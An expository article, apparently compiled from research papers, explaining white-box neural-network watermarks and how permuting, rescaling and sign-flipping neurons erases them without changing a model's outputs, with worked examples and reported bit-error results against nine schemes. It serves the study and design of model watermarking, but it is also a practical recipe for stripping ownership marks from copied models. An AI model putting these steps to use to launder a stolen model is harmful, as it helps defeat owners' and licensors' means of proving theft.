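# Neuron Permutation and Structural Obfuscation Against White-Box Watermark Checks

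## What a white-box watermark check reads from a model's weights

A white-box watermark is an ownership message that a model's owner embeds in a neural network's weights or internal activations during training. A verifier can later extract the message from a suspect model with a secret key. The check is called white-box because the verifier needs access to the model's internals, whereas in a black-box check the verifier only sends the model inputs and examines its outputs.

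Anyone who holds a model's weights can edit them, and some edits are function-preserving, meaning the model still gives the same output for every input. The simplest is permutation, which reorders the neurons in a layer and makes many published watermarks unreadable. Structural obfuscation also changes the architecture, for instance by adding neurons whose effects cancel out. Both work because the checks read particular numbers at particular positions, and the network can give the same output with those numbers in other positions.

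### Neurons, weights and normalization

A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, sums the products, usually adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function. In many image networks that function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies this activation by its own weight, and together these weights are the first neuron's outgoing weights. A layer's incoming weights form a matrix with one row per neuron, and the outgoing weights of neuron *k* fill column *k* of the next layer's matrix.

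In a convolutional layer, the usual kind in image networks, a neuron is a channel. It slides a small filter across the layer's input and produces a map of activations. The filter has a separate grid of weights, often 3 × 3, for each channel of the preceding layer.

Batch normalization often follows such a layer. It turns each channel's value *x* into γ(*x* − μ)/σ + β, where μ and σ are a mean and a standard deviation recorded during training and fixed afterwards, and the scale γ and shift β are learned parameters. Yan, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *And Then There Were None*, note that slight changes to these parameters can severely reduce a model's accuracy. This sensitivity attracted watermark designers because a thief cannot change γ at random and keep a working model.

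### Why owners mark models, and when a verifier sees the weights

Training a good model takes data, computing time and skilled people, but copying one takes almost none of these. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues proposed the first watermark of this kind in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017), with model-sharing sites and future model shops in mind. They noted that an owner can train a different message into each customer's copy and so trace a leaked copy to its source. Customers with a valid license can also misuse a model. In *Don’t Forget to Sign the Gradients!* (2021), Aramoon, Chen and Qu describe a company that licenses a model for one product and quietly uses it in another, and a buyer who resells a licensed model at a lower price.

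The owner can easily get the suspect's weights if the copy is posted on a download site or a licence gives the owner a right of audit. More often, the suspect runs the model behind an interface and has good reason to keep the weights private, so the owner needs a lawsuit or an investigation to get them. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes the expected sequence, in which the owner first gathers evidence by querying the model from outside and then gains access to its internals through law enforcement. The suspect therefore has time to edit the weights before anyone inspects them.

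### The scheme of Uchida and colleagues

The extractor is the fixed procedure that turns selected weights or activations into bits. In Uchida and colleagues' scheme, it requires the index of one layer and a secret matrix *X*. Their main experiment used a convolutional layer with 64 filters, each with a 3 × 3 grid of weights for each of 64 input channels, for a total of 36,864 weights.

1. Average the weights over the 64 filters. This leaves 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 numbers, written in a fixed order as a vector *w*.
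2. Multiply *w* by *X*, which has one row per message bit and one column per entry of *w*. For a 256-bit message this gives 256 sums.
3. Read each sum as 1 if it is zero or positive, and as 0 if it is negative.
4. Compare the resulting bits with the owner's message.

An ordinary network would give random bits here, so the owner has to train the message in. Training normally minimizes a task loss, which measures the model's mistakes. Uchida and colleagues minimize the task loss plus λ times a watermark loss, with λ = 0.01. The watermark loss is −Σ (*b* log *y* + (1 − *b*) log(1 − *y*)), summed over the message bits, where *b* is the desired bit and *y* is the corresponding sum after the sigmoid function maps it to a value between 0 and 1. This loss shrinks as each sum moves to the correct side of zero.

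Large networks have many sets of weights that perform about equally well, and the extra term steers training towards one that also encodes the message. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, the marked network had a test error of 7.97%, against 8.04% for an unmarked one. Writing the message into an already trained network without regard to the task had raised the test error to 10.57% by the time all the bits were correct.

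If each row of *X* picks out a single entry of *w*, training pushes many weights to conspicuously large values, which an outsider may notice. Uchida and colleagues therefore preferred a matrix of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, which spreads every bit over all the entries of *w*. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) explains that the bits can share the same weights without interfering with each other because the random rows are nearly orthogonal. The message should have fewer bits than *w* has entries.

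Uchida and colleagues average over a layer's filters in step 1 because the order of the filters is arbitrary, provided the next layer's weights are reordered to match. The average is the same whatever the order of the filters, but the entries of *w* still follow the order of the input channels, which are the neurons of the preceding layer.

### A three-neuron example

Yan and colleagues describe the same scheme but average in the other direction, over each neuron's inputs. In a layer without filters, this leaves one number per neuron. This version is easier to follow by hand and can be shown with a network that has two inputs, three ReLU neurons without biases, and one output.

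| Neuron | Incoming weights | Average | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| B | (−2, 0) | −1 | 2 |
| C | (1, 0) | 0.5 | −1 |

For the input (1, 1), the three weighted sums are 4, −2 and 1. ReLU turns the −2 into zero, and the output is 4 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3.

The extractor multiplies the averages, *w* = (2, −1, 0.5), by a secret matrix with three rows. It does not use the outgoing weights.

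| Row of *X* | Sum | Bit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 2, −1) | 2 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 |

The owner's message is 1, 0, 0, and the check finds it.

### Bit error rate and the decision threshold

A suspect model has usually undergone further training or compression, so a verifier cannot require a perfect match. Verifiers usually measure the bit error rate (BER), the share of extracted bits that differ from the owner's message. An untouched copy has a BER of 0, while an unrelated model should have a BER near 50%, because a random *X* chosen independently of the model's weights makes each extracted bit equally likely to be 0 or 1.

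The threshold is calculated from the same coin flips. For a message of *N* bits, an unrelated model makes at most *e* errors with probability (C(*N*,0) + C(*N*,1) + … + C(*N*,*e*)) / 2ᴺ, where C(*N*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* bits out of *N*. Aramoon, Chen and Qu require this probability to stay below 0.003. A 16-bit message then needs at least 14 correct bits, a 32-bit message 25, and a 64-bit message 44. The tolerated BER therefore rises with message length, from 12.5% at 16 bits to about 31% at 64. The three bits in the example are too few to serve as evidence, since one unrelated model in eight would match them all.

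Most published schemes have thresholds closer to the chance level than that. In 2023, Yan and colleagues calculated thresholds for nine of them, ranging from 34.50% to 46.26%, with 43.86% for the scheme of Uchida and colleagues. An attacker can escape such a check without erasing every bit by pushing the BER to about 50%, because the model then looks like an unrelated one.

### Checks that read activations or normalization parameters

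The scheme above reads weights. A second family reads activations, and its best-known member is DeepSigns. Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar (2018) argue in *DeepSigns* that activations offer more room for a message than weights, since they depend on the input as well as on the model. Their verifier feeds the suspect model a secret selection of inputs, about 1% of the training data, taken from classes the owner chose beforehand. For each class, the verifier averages the activations of one hidden layer over the inputs, which gives one number per feature of that layer. As in the scheme above, it then multiplies these averages by a secret random matrix, applies the sigmoid, and reads values above 0.5 as 1, which is the same as taking the sign of each sum. During training, an extra loss term moves the class averages until they yield the right bits.

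*DICTION* (2022) describes these schemes and the weight-based ones with one formula, in which one function selects features from the model and another projects them to bits. The two kinds of scheme differ only in which features they select.

The third family relies on passports, secret arrays of numbers from which a model's normalization parameters can be computed. In *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, Fan, Ng and Chan (2019) showed that a rival can leave a watermarked network unchanged and search for a different secret matrix that extracts a message of the rival's choosing. Forging a 256-bit watermark against the scheme of Uchida and colleagues took them about 50 seconds. To counter this attack, they proposed DeepIPR, a passport scheme that ties the proof of ownership to the model's accuracy.

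In DeepIPR, the scale γ of a channel is the average result of applying that channel's filter to a passport, and a second passport gives the shift β in the same way. The signs of the scales encode the owner's signature, one bit per channel. Training sets these signs by adding a penalty of max(0.1 − γ*b*, 0) for each channel, where *b* is the channel's signature bit, written as +1 or −1. The penalty is zero only when γ has the same sign as *b* and a magnitude of at least 0.1.

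In the version that keeps the passports private, training alternates between ordinary normalization parameters and ones computed from the passports, and customers receive only the ordinary ones. *CHIP* (2025), a later passport scheme, describes how, in a dispute, the owner swaps the passport layers into the suspect model and reads the signs. The model must also still perform well with those layers in place. When Fan and colleagues tested a network on CIFAR-10 with forged passports, its accuracy fell to about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

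### Position, size and sign

All three families assume that each number the verifier needs is at a known position in the suspect model, with its original size and sign. Yan and colleagues identified this dependence in 2022 and called it "intrinsic locality".

In the example, the first column of *X* is meant for neuron A, but the extractor doesn't check whether the first average still belongs to A. The size of an average determines how much its neuron contributes to each sum, and reversing its sign reverses the contribution. The same holds for average activations in DeepSigns. In DeepIPR, each part of a passport belongs to a particular input channel, each signature bit belongs to a particular output channel, and the computed γ and β suit only activations of the original scale.

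Some checks depend on the weights less completely than others. One scheme for image generators takes its bits from the signs of γ, so the sizes of those parameters don't affect the message, though the bits must still appear in the right order. Most extractors also need the layer to have its original number of neurons, because otherwise the matrix multiplication cannot run.

The network itself doesn't require any of this. It computes the same output as long as each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights stay consistent with each other.

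### The attacker's position

The attacker has a complete copy of the watermarked model and can change any weight in it. Yan and colleagues assume that the attacker has no training data, doesn't know the watermarking method, and can't be certain that the model contains a watermark. The lack of data is part of the attacker's motive, since someone with the owner's dataset could train a model legally. The edited model must stay as useful as the original, and Yan and colleagues add that the editing must require fewer resources than training a model from scratch.

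Aramoon, Chen and Qu assume a stronger opponent, who knows all existing watermarking methods, has the computing power to train a model, and owns a small dataset for the task. This is the more cautious assumption for a defender. An attack is a wider threat when it requires less, however, because nearly everyone who holds the weights can use one that succeeds without data or knowledge of the scheme.

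Fine-tuning, which continues training without the watermark loss, requires the attacker to have data and computing time, and all 256 bits survived it in tests by Uchida and colleagues. Pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, requires neither, but removing enough weights to damage the watermark also reduces the network's accuracy. In the same network, the message was intact with 65% of the marked layer's weights removed and had only two wrong bits at 80%.

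## Reordering, rescaling and sign-flipping neurons without changing the output

An attacker can avoid the drawbacks of fine-tuning and pruning by making edits that don't change the network's output. Reordering a layer's neurons, rescaling them, and flipping their signs are three such edits, and they require only the weights and a few matrix multiplications. In each case, the attacker changes a neuron's incoming weights and cancels the effect with a matching change later in the network.

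### Permutation and rescaling

A ReLU network with one hidden layer outputs *W*₂ ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *b*₂, where *x* is the input. Each row of *W*₁ holds one hidden neuron's incoming weights, and each column of *W*₂ holds one hidden neuron's outgoing weights. The vectors *b*₁ and *b*₂ hold the biases of the hidden and output layers.

A permutation matrix *P* has a single 1 in each row and each column, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying *W*₁ by *P* on the left puts its rows in a new order, and multiplying *W*₂ by *P*⁻¹ on the right puts its columns in the same new order. ReLU acts on each number separately, so it makes no difference whether the reordering happens before or after it: ReLU(*Pz*) = *P* ReLU(*z*). The edited network computes

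*W*₂*P*⁻¹ ReLU(*PW*₁*x* + *Pb*₁) + *b*₂ = *W*₂*P*⁻¹*P* ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *b*₂,

and *P*⁻¹*P* cancels. Both halves of the edit are necessary. As De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023), in *Find the Lady*, point out, reordering one layer alone is likely to alter the output, because the next layer then multiplies each activation by a weight meant for another neuron.

Rescaling works with ReLU because ReLU(*dz*) = *d* ReLU(*z*) for any positive number *d*. Both sides equal *dz* when *z* is positive and zero otherwise. An attacker can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by *d* and divide its outgoing weights by *d* without changing the output. The equation fails for negative factors. With *d* = −1 and *z* = 2, for example, the left side is ReLU(−2) = 0 and the right side is −2.

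An attacker can permute and rescale neurons at once. Let *D* be a diagonal matrix with one positive factor per neuron, let *P* be the permutation matrix, and let *M* = *DP*. The attacker replaces *W*₁ with *MW*₁, *b*₁ with *Mb*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*M*⁻¹. In a deeper network, every hidden layer can have its own matrix, so the weights of layer *l* become *M*ₗ*W*ₗ*M*ₗ₋₁⁻¹. Only the network's inputs and final outputs must stay unchanged, because users expect the pixels and classes in their usual order.

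A layer's weights therefore change when either its own neurons or those of the preceding layer are transformed. The extractor of Uchida and colleagues averages over the marked layer's filters, so only a reordering of the preceding layer affects it.

### The three-neuron example after each edit

In the three-neuron network from the previous section, neurons A, B and C have average incoming weights 2, −1 and 0.5, and the owner's message is 100. Suppose an attacker swaps A and B, together with their outgoing weights. For the input (1, 1) the weighted sums are now −2, 4 and 1, the activations are 0, 4 and 1, and the output is 0 × 2 + 4 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 3, as before. B's average now comes first in the extractor's list.

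Suppose instead that the attacker leaves the order alone, multiplies C's incoming weights by 4 and divides its outgoing weight by 4. C's activation rises from 1 to 4, its outgoing weight goes from −1 to −0.25, and its contribution to the output is still −1.

| Network | Averages | Extractor's sums | Bits | Output for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1, 0.5 | 2.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 100 | 3 |
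| A and B swapped | −1, 2, 0.5 | −0.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 011 | 3 |
| C rescaled by 4 | 2, −1, 2 | 4, 1, −2 | 110 | 3 |

The swap changes all three bits, while the rescaling changes only one. The extractor's first sum adds the averages of A and C, which are both positive. Multiplying them by positive factors keeps them positive, so no rescaling can change the first bit.

### Sign flips through batch normalization

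Many image networks place batch normalization between the linear layer and ReLU. Yan and colleagues use this arrangement to reverse signs. For a neuron with incoming weights *w* and bias *b*, the number that enters ReLU is

γ(*w*·*x* + *b* − μ)/σ + β.

If the attacker negates *w*, *b* and the recorded mean μ, the expression in brackets changes sign. Negating the scale γ as well cancels this change. The standard deviation σ and the shift β stay the same. ReLU receives the same number as before, so the outgoing weights also stay the same.

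If neuron A is followed by a batch normalization step with μ = 2, σ = 1, γ = 1 and β = 2, the step leaves every number unchanged, so for the input (1, 1) the neuron still sends 4 into ReLU. After the flip, A has incoming weights (−3, −1), μ = −2 and γ = −1. The weighted sum is −4, subtracting the new mean gives −2, multiplying by γ gives 2, and adding β gives 4. However, A's average weight has gone from 2 to −2, so the extractor now reads 000, which differs in a bit that rescaling could not change.

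Batch normalization also gives the attacker more freedom in rescaling. Multiplying *w*, *b*, μ and σ by the same positive number leaves the normalized value unchanged, so the next layer needs no correction. The attacker can also multiply γ and β by a different positive number and divide the outgoing weights by it. The incoming and outgoing weights can therefore be scaled by unrelated factors.

For each layer, Yan and colleagues draw a random order for the neurons and a random positive factor and sign for each neuron, then apply the three edits in sequence. Each edit leaves the network's output unchanged, so the full sequence does too.

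### Which linear changes a ReLU layer allows

A verifier who wants to undo such edits needs to know which other edits an attacker could make. Li, Wang and Liew (2023), in *Linear Functionality Equivalence Attack against Deep Neural Network Watermarks*, studied this for modules with a linear layer followed by ReLU and then, optionally, batch normalization. Their attack multiplies a module's weights, biases, recorded means, γ and β by a single matrix φ, scales the recorded variances by the squares of φ's entries, and multiplies the next module's weights by φ⁻¹ to cancel the change. They prove that permutations combined with positive rescalings always preserve the function, and that no larger group of invertible matrices does.

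Their proof rules out two further changes. The first is multiplying a neuron by zero or a negative number, which fails because ReLU discards negative values. The second is adding one neuron's weighted sum to another's. Suppose the attacker replaces a neuron's sum *m*₁ with *m*₁ + *m*₂, where *m*₂ is another neuron's sum. If the original sums are 2 and −1, the activations should be 2 and 0, but the edited layer gives 1 and 0. If they are 3 and −2, the activations should be 3 and 0, but the edited layer again gives 1 and 0. No choice of weights in the next layer can recover the difference between the two cases.

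This argument covers one elementary change at a time. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, give a fuller proof for all invertible matrices and most activation functions. They look for matrices *A* and *B* such that applying *A* before the activation function *s* has the same effect as applying *B* after it: *s*(*Az*) = *Bs*(*z*) for every *z*.

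1. Differentiate the *i*th output with respect to *z*ⱼ. This gives *s*′(Σₖ *a*ᵢₖ*z*ₖ) *a*ᵢⱼ = *b*ᵢⱼ *s*′(*z*ⱼ), where *s*′ is the slope of *s*.
2. Choose *j* so that *a*ᵢⱼ is not zero. The right side depends only on *z*ⱼ. If row *i* of *A* had another non-zero entry, changing the corresponding *z*ₖ would change the left side, since the slope of a non-linear function varies.
3. Each row of *A* therefore has exactly one non-zero entry. Because *A* is invertible, these entries lie in different columns, and *A* is a permutation combined with one factor per neuron.

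The last step is to find which factors can rescale a single neuron without changing the network's output. For ReLU, these are the positive numbers. The proof requires only that the activation function *s* is neither constant nor linear and is differentiable except at finitely many points.

Godfrey and colleagues also tested the distinction on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They multiplied one layer's weights either by a random permutation with positive scaling factors or by a random rotation, which mixes neurons. They then froze the network up to that layer and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy with the rescaled permutation than with the rotation.

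The sign flip of Yan and colleagues is consistent with these results. In the modules of Li and colleagues, batch normalization comes after ReLU, so a negated sum would go straight into ReLU. In Yan and colleagues' arrangement, batch normalization restores the sign before ReLU, so the input to ReLU is unchanged.

The theorem also assumes that one matrix acts on all of a module's parameters. An attacker who treats them separately can, even when batch normalization comes last, negate a neuron's γ, β and outgoing weights while leaving its incoming weights unchanged. The neuron's output then changes sign after ReLU, and the negated outgoing weights cancel the change in the next layer. The theorem therefore doesn't cover every function-preserving edit to such a module.

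### Tanh, sigmoid and other activation functions

Permutation works with any activation function, provided all neurons in the layer use the same one. Whether rescaling and sign changes work depends on the function, as *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) explains. Tanh and the sigmoid, two common alternatives to ReLU, are S-shaped curves, with tanh ranging from −1 to 1 and the sigmoid from 0 to 1. Both flatten out for large inputs, so rescaling fails. For example, tanh(2) is about 0.96, but 2 tanh(1) is about 1.52.

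Since tanh(−*z*) = −tanh(*z*), an attacker can negate a tanh neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, and the two sign changes cancel even without batch normalization. Li and colleagues' conclusion that modules with tanh or sigmoid allow only permutations is therefore too narrow for tanh. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey of such changes, includes this sign flip among the standard examples.

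The sigmoid allows a similar change, because sigmoid(−*z*) = 1 − sigmoid(*z*). If the outgoing weight is *v*, then *v* sigmoid(*z*) = *v* − *v* sigmoid(−*z*). The attacker negates the incoming and outgoing weights and adds the leftover constant *v* to the next layer's bias. Li and colleagues and Godfrey and colleagues consider only multiplication by a matrix, so their analyses don't cover this change, which also requires adding a constant.

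| Activation function | Factors other than 1 | Correction in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | any positive number | divide the outgoing weights by the factor |
| Leaky ReLU (shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them) | any positive number | divide the outgoing weights by the factor |
| Tanh | −1 | negate the outgoing weights |
| Sigmoid | −1 | negate the outgoing weights and add their old values to the biases |
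| GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) | none | none |

Rescaling almost works for GELU because GELU is close to ReLU. Godfrey and colleagues calculated the error for standard normal inputs and found that the typical error, divided by the scaling factor, approaches 0.127 as the factor grows. This is small, but the edit no longer preserves the function.

### When the output determines the weights

Robert Hecht-Nielsen described the exchange of hidden neurons in 1990 and asked whether any other changes preserve a network's output. Héctor Sussmann answered the question for tanh networks with one hidden layer in 1992, long before the watermark attacks. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) restates his theorem for networks with one input and one output: two irreducible networks compute the same function only if exchanging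 and negating hidden neurons turns one into the other.

A network is irreducible if none of its hidden neurons is redundant. A neuron is redundant if its incoming or outgoing weights are all zero, or if its incoming weights and bias are identical to another neuron's or exactly opposite. In each case, a smaller network could compute the same function. Almost all choices of weights give an irreducible network, but an attacker can deliberately make a network reducible by adding redundant neurons.

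Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (1993), extended the result to tanh networks of any depth. They assume that all weights and biases are non-zero, that the biases in a layer differ in absolute value, and that ratios between certain weights do not equal any of a set of simple fractions. Under these conditions, two networks with the same output for every input have the same number of layers, the same number of neurons in each, and the same weights up to permutations and sign changes. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) describes this as the first such result for networks with several layers.

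The proof extends the network's output to complex-number inputs, where tanh has poles, points at which it becomes infinite. The poles of a first-layer neuron are evenly spaced along a line, and their spacing and position depend on its weight and bias. In the second layer, infinitely many new poles accumulate around each first-layer pole, and this repeats in every later layer. This nested pattern can be determined from the output function alone, and Fefferman and Markel use it to recover the layers and weights one after another.

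ReLU networks have no equally general guarantee. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) shows that some allow only permutations and positive rescalings, while others have further "hidden" symmetries. Neuron B in the example shows how extra freedom can arise. Its weighted sum is −2 times the first input. If that input is a pixel's brightness, which is never negative, B always outputs zero, and an attacker can give it any outgoing weight. Limiting the range of inputs creates no such freedom in tanh networks because, as *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) notes, tanh is analytic, and two analytic functions that agree on even a small region of inputs agree everywhere.

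Grigsby and colleagues prove that if no layer is narrower than the input, some settings of the weights have no hidden symmetries. Zhao and colleagues report that in the Grigsby group's experiments, such settings become more common as layers widen and less common as networks deepen. Li and colleagues' theorem covers only changes that work for every network of a given type, so an attacker who studies one particular network may find more.

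### Convolutions, recurrent units and residual connections

In a convolutional layer, the attacker moves or rescales whole filters, and in the next layer moves the matching grid of weights in every filter. Li and colleagues note that the weights in each grid must keep their arrangement because they correspond to neighbouring positions in the image. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small patch, doesn't interfere, because the largest value stays the largest after multiplication by a positive number. Where a convolutional layer feeds an ordinary one, each channel supplies a block of inputs, one per image position, and the attacker moves the weights for that block together.

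Recurrent units process sequences and feed their own output back in at the next step. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) keeps a list of numbers, its state *h*, and updates it at each step to (1 − *z*)*h* + *zc*. Here *c* is a proposed new state from a tanh layer, and *z* comes from a sigmoid layer and controls how much of *c* replaces *h*. Another sigmoid layer controls how much the old state contributes to *c*.

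These lists combine entry by entry, so the attacker must apply the same reordering to the rows of all three weight matrices, the columns that multiply the previous state, the starting state, and the matching columns in the next layer. Li and colleagues allow only permutations here, but the sign change for tanh also works. The attacker negates one neuron's weights in the tanh layer, its starting state, and every column that multiplies its state in the unit and the next layer. The sigmoid layers then give the same values as before, and that neuron's state has the opposite sign at every step.

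Residual connections constrain reordering more tightly. A residual block adds its input *x* to the output *g*(*x*) of a few layers, entry by entry, so both must be reordered in the same way. For example, if *x* is (5, 1) and *g*(*x*) is (2, 7), the sum is (7, 8). Reordering only *g*(*x*) gives (5, 1) + (7, 2) = (12, 3), which no later reordering can turn into (7, 8). Reordering both gives (8, 7), which is the correct sum in the new order.

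The attacker must therefore use one matrix *M* for both parts of the sum. Li and colleagues show how it travels through the block:

*M*(*x* + *g*(*x*)) = *Mx* + *Mg*(*M*⁻¹(*Mx*)).

The attacker multiplies *M*⁻¹ into the branch's first layer and *M* into its last layer, so the block's output reaches the next block in the new order. Godfrey and colleagues state the same condition for any layers joined by a sequence of residual connections. Residual connections don't tie neurons strictly inside a branch to neurons in other layers, so the attacker can reorder them freely.

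Some blocks also have a linear layer on the shortcut, usually where the number of channels changes. The attacker can then apply a new matrix at the end of both paths, independent of the one before the block. The constraint reduces the number of independent orders in a residual network, but every layer can still be reordered. Transformers also contain places where no activation function separates two linear maps, which allows many changes beyond permutation and rescaling.

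### The number of versions and the effect of rounding

A layer of *n* neurons has *n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1 possible orders. For 64 neurons this is about 10⁸⁹, and for 512 neurons about 10¹¹⁶⁶. When several layers can be reordered independently, their counts multiply, and rescaling adds a continuous range of versions for each order. A verifier can't search all of these versions but doesn't need to, because comparing each of 512 suspect neurons with each of the owner's 512 takes only 262,144 comparisons.

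The derivations above assume exact arithmetic, but computers round each result to a limited number of digits. Reordering neurons changes the order in which the next layer adds its terms, which can change the last digit of the sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, and adding them in the reverse order gives 0.6. Rescaling by a power of two, such as the factor of 4 in the example, causes no rounding as long as the numbers stay within the computer's range, but rescaling by other factors usually does.

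Such differences are normally far too small to matter. Yan and colleagues applied all three edits to nine watermarked models, and no model's performance score changed in any reported digit. An image classifier, for example, stayed at 91.55% accuracy. The scores have at most two decimals, so they may not reflect tiny changes in individual outputs, but a rounding error changes a predicted class only when two classes are almost tied.

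Carelessly chosen scaling factors can still change the output. The largest number in the common 16-bit half-precision format is 65,504, so rescaling an activation of 100 by 1,000 would exceed it. Batch normalization can also introduce a small error, because software usually divides by √(*V* + ε), where *V* is the recorded variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the attacker multiplies the incoming weights by *d* and *V* by *d*², ε stays the same and the factors don't quite cancel. Storing *d*²(*V* + ε) − ε as the new variance removes the error.

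## How these changes break published watermarks

Yan and colleagues tested these edits on nine published schemes in *Cracking White-box DNN Watermarks via Invariant Neuron Transforms* (released in 2022, published at KDD 2023). When they combined reordering, rescaling and sign flips, all nine checks extracted messages that matched the owner's about as well as random bits would.

### The nine schemes and the models they marked

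Yan and colleagues trained one marked model for each scheme, using the scheme designers' code and settings. They used the message "this is my signature" every time.

| Scheme | What the extractor reads | Model and data |
|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | Signs of weighted sums of average weights | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 |
| DeepSigns | Signs of weighted sums of average activations | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 |
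| RIGA | Weights, passed through a small neural network | Inception-v3, photos of faces |
| Greedy Residuals | Signs of averages over the largest weights | ResNet-18, photos of objects |
| IPR-GAN | Signs of the normalization scales γ | DCGAN, an image generator trained on photos of birds |
| IPR-IC | Signs of a recurrent network's internal state | ResNet-50 with a recurrent network that writes captions |
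| Lottery Verification | Which weights a pruned network has kept | ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
| DeepIPR | Signs of γ computed from a passport, plus accuracy with the passport | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 |
| Passport-aware normalization | As DeepIPR, with an extra network between passport and γ | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 |

The random scaling factors in the attack were powers of two from 1 to 65,536, and all nine models kept their performance.

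### Bit error rates after each edit

Before the attack, every scheme had a BER of 0. The table gives the BER in percent after each edit alone and after all three.

| Scheme | Reordering | Rescaling | Sign flips | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | 54.38 | 46.88 | 66.25 | 50.63 |
| DeepSigns | 51.88 | 47.50 | 59.38 | 50.63 |
| RIGA | 33.66 | 44.18 | 52.03 | 49.78 |
| Greedy Residuals | 47.66 | 2.73 | 51.95 | 52.34 |
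| IPR-GAN | 46.88 | 0 | 50.00 | 52.46 |
| IPR-IC | 48.13 | 0 | 50.00 | 51.25 |
| Lottery Verification | 48.39 | 0 | 0 | 48.39 |
| DeepIPR | 50.43 | 48.28 | 50.00 | 52.15 |
| Passport-aware normalization | 50.54 | 22.05 | 44.77 | 51.73 |

Reordering neurons works against more schemes than any other single edit, bringing the bit error rate (BER) within five percentage points of 50% for eight of the nine. Rescaling has little or no effect on four of them. An attacker who doesn't know the scheme can't tell which edit will work, but can apply all three with almost no extra work.

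Uchida and colleagues' scheme fails under every edit because its sums depend on the position, size and sign of each average. Rescaling by factors as large as 65,536 can make a few neurons dominate every sum. Rescaling fewer than 10% of the neurons was enough to erase the message, whereas reordering and sign flips had to affect a larger share.

The sign flips raised the BER to 66.25%, well above chance. Flipping every neuron would reverse every sum and therefore every bit, giving a BER of 100%, so a random draw that flips most of the larger averages can make more than half the bits wrong. A verifier might find such a high BER suspicious, but adding the other two edits lowered it to 50.63%.

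Yan and colleagues also correct an earlier evaluation by Lukas and colleagues, who used reordering against DeepSigns but thought it would not work against other white-box schemes, including the one by Uchida and colleagues. The averaging in that scheme does not protect it when the attacker reorders the preceding layer.

DeepSigns has nearly the same pattern of errors because it applies the same kind of secret matrix to activations. Sign flips leave the input to ReLU unchanged, but they still affect DeepSigns because, as Yan and colleagues describe it, the marked activations are the direct output of a layer's weights, before normalization restores the sign.

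IPR-GAN and IPR-IC encode their messages only in signs, so rescaling leaves both messages intact. Reordering neurons moves the signs to other positions, and flipping a random half of the signs makes about half the bits wrong. Sign flips work on IPR-IC because its recurrent network uses tanh.

Greedy Residuals also reads bits from signs, but it uses the signs of averages over selected weights. The extractor averages neighboring weights in small groups, keeps the half of those averages with the largest absolute values, and averages again. If all the weights used for a bit are scaled by the same factor, neither their ranking nor the sign of their average changes. Only bits computed from weights with different scaling factors can flip, which probably explains the BER of 2.73%, or 7 wrong bits out of 256.

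Even so few errors can matter because the owner's message is an identity encrypted with RSA, a standard public-key method. Yan and colleagues point out that a message with a few wrong bits no longer matches that identity. A verifier who only compares the BER with a threshold would still accept the message.

Lottery Verification protects a pruned network, in which most weights are zero. The owner arranges the pattern of kept and removed weights so that part of it forms a QR code. Rescaling and sign flips don't change which weights are zero, so the code survives both. Reordering neurons, however, moves whole rows and columns of the pattern. Editing about 20% of the neurons made the code unreadable, even though QR codes can correct some errors.

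### RIGA sorts the weights in only one of two places

Wang and Kerschbaum designed RIGA to produce a watermark that outsiders could not detect. They trained a second neural network, the detector, to distinguish marked weights from unmarked ones, and at the same time trained the marked model to keep the detector from telling the difference. Because the order of neurons is arbitrary, they sorted the weights before giving them to the detector so that it could not rely on that order.

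RIGA replaces the secret matrix of Uchida and colleagues with a trained extractor, a network with one hidden layer. The extractor still takes each weight at a fixed input and has no built-in protection against reordering, and RIGA does not sort the weights first. Applying all three edits to the third convolutional layer of Inception-v3 raised the bit error rate (BER) to 49.78%, while the model's accuracy stayed at 95.90%.

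Reordering alone raised it to only 33.66%. This is below 34.50%, the lowest of the thresholds Yan and colleagues later calculated for nine schemes, so a verifier might still have recognized the copy. As a defense, they suggest sorting the weights during embedding so that the owner can restore the order before extraction. Sorting by value would not be enough against an attacker who also rescales neurons or flips their signs, because both edits change the values and therefore the sorted order.

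### The owner's passport stops fitting the model

Besides the signature, DeepIPR checks the model's accuracy with the owner's passport in place. Before the attack, the marked ResNet-18 classified 67.94% of images correctly with its ordinary normalization parameters and 67.89% with the private passport. After all three edits, the ordinary accuracy was still 67.94%, but the accuracy with the passport fell to 0.30%. Random guessing among CIFAR-100's 100 classes would give 1%.

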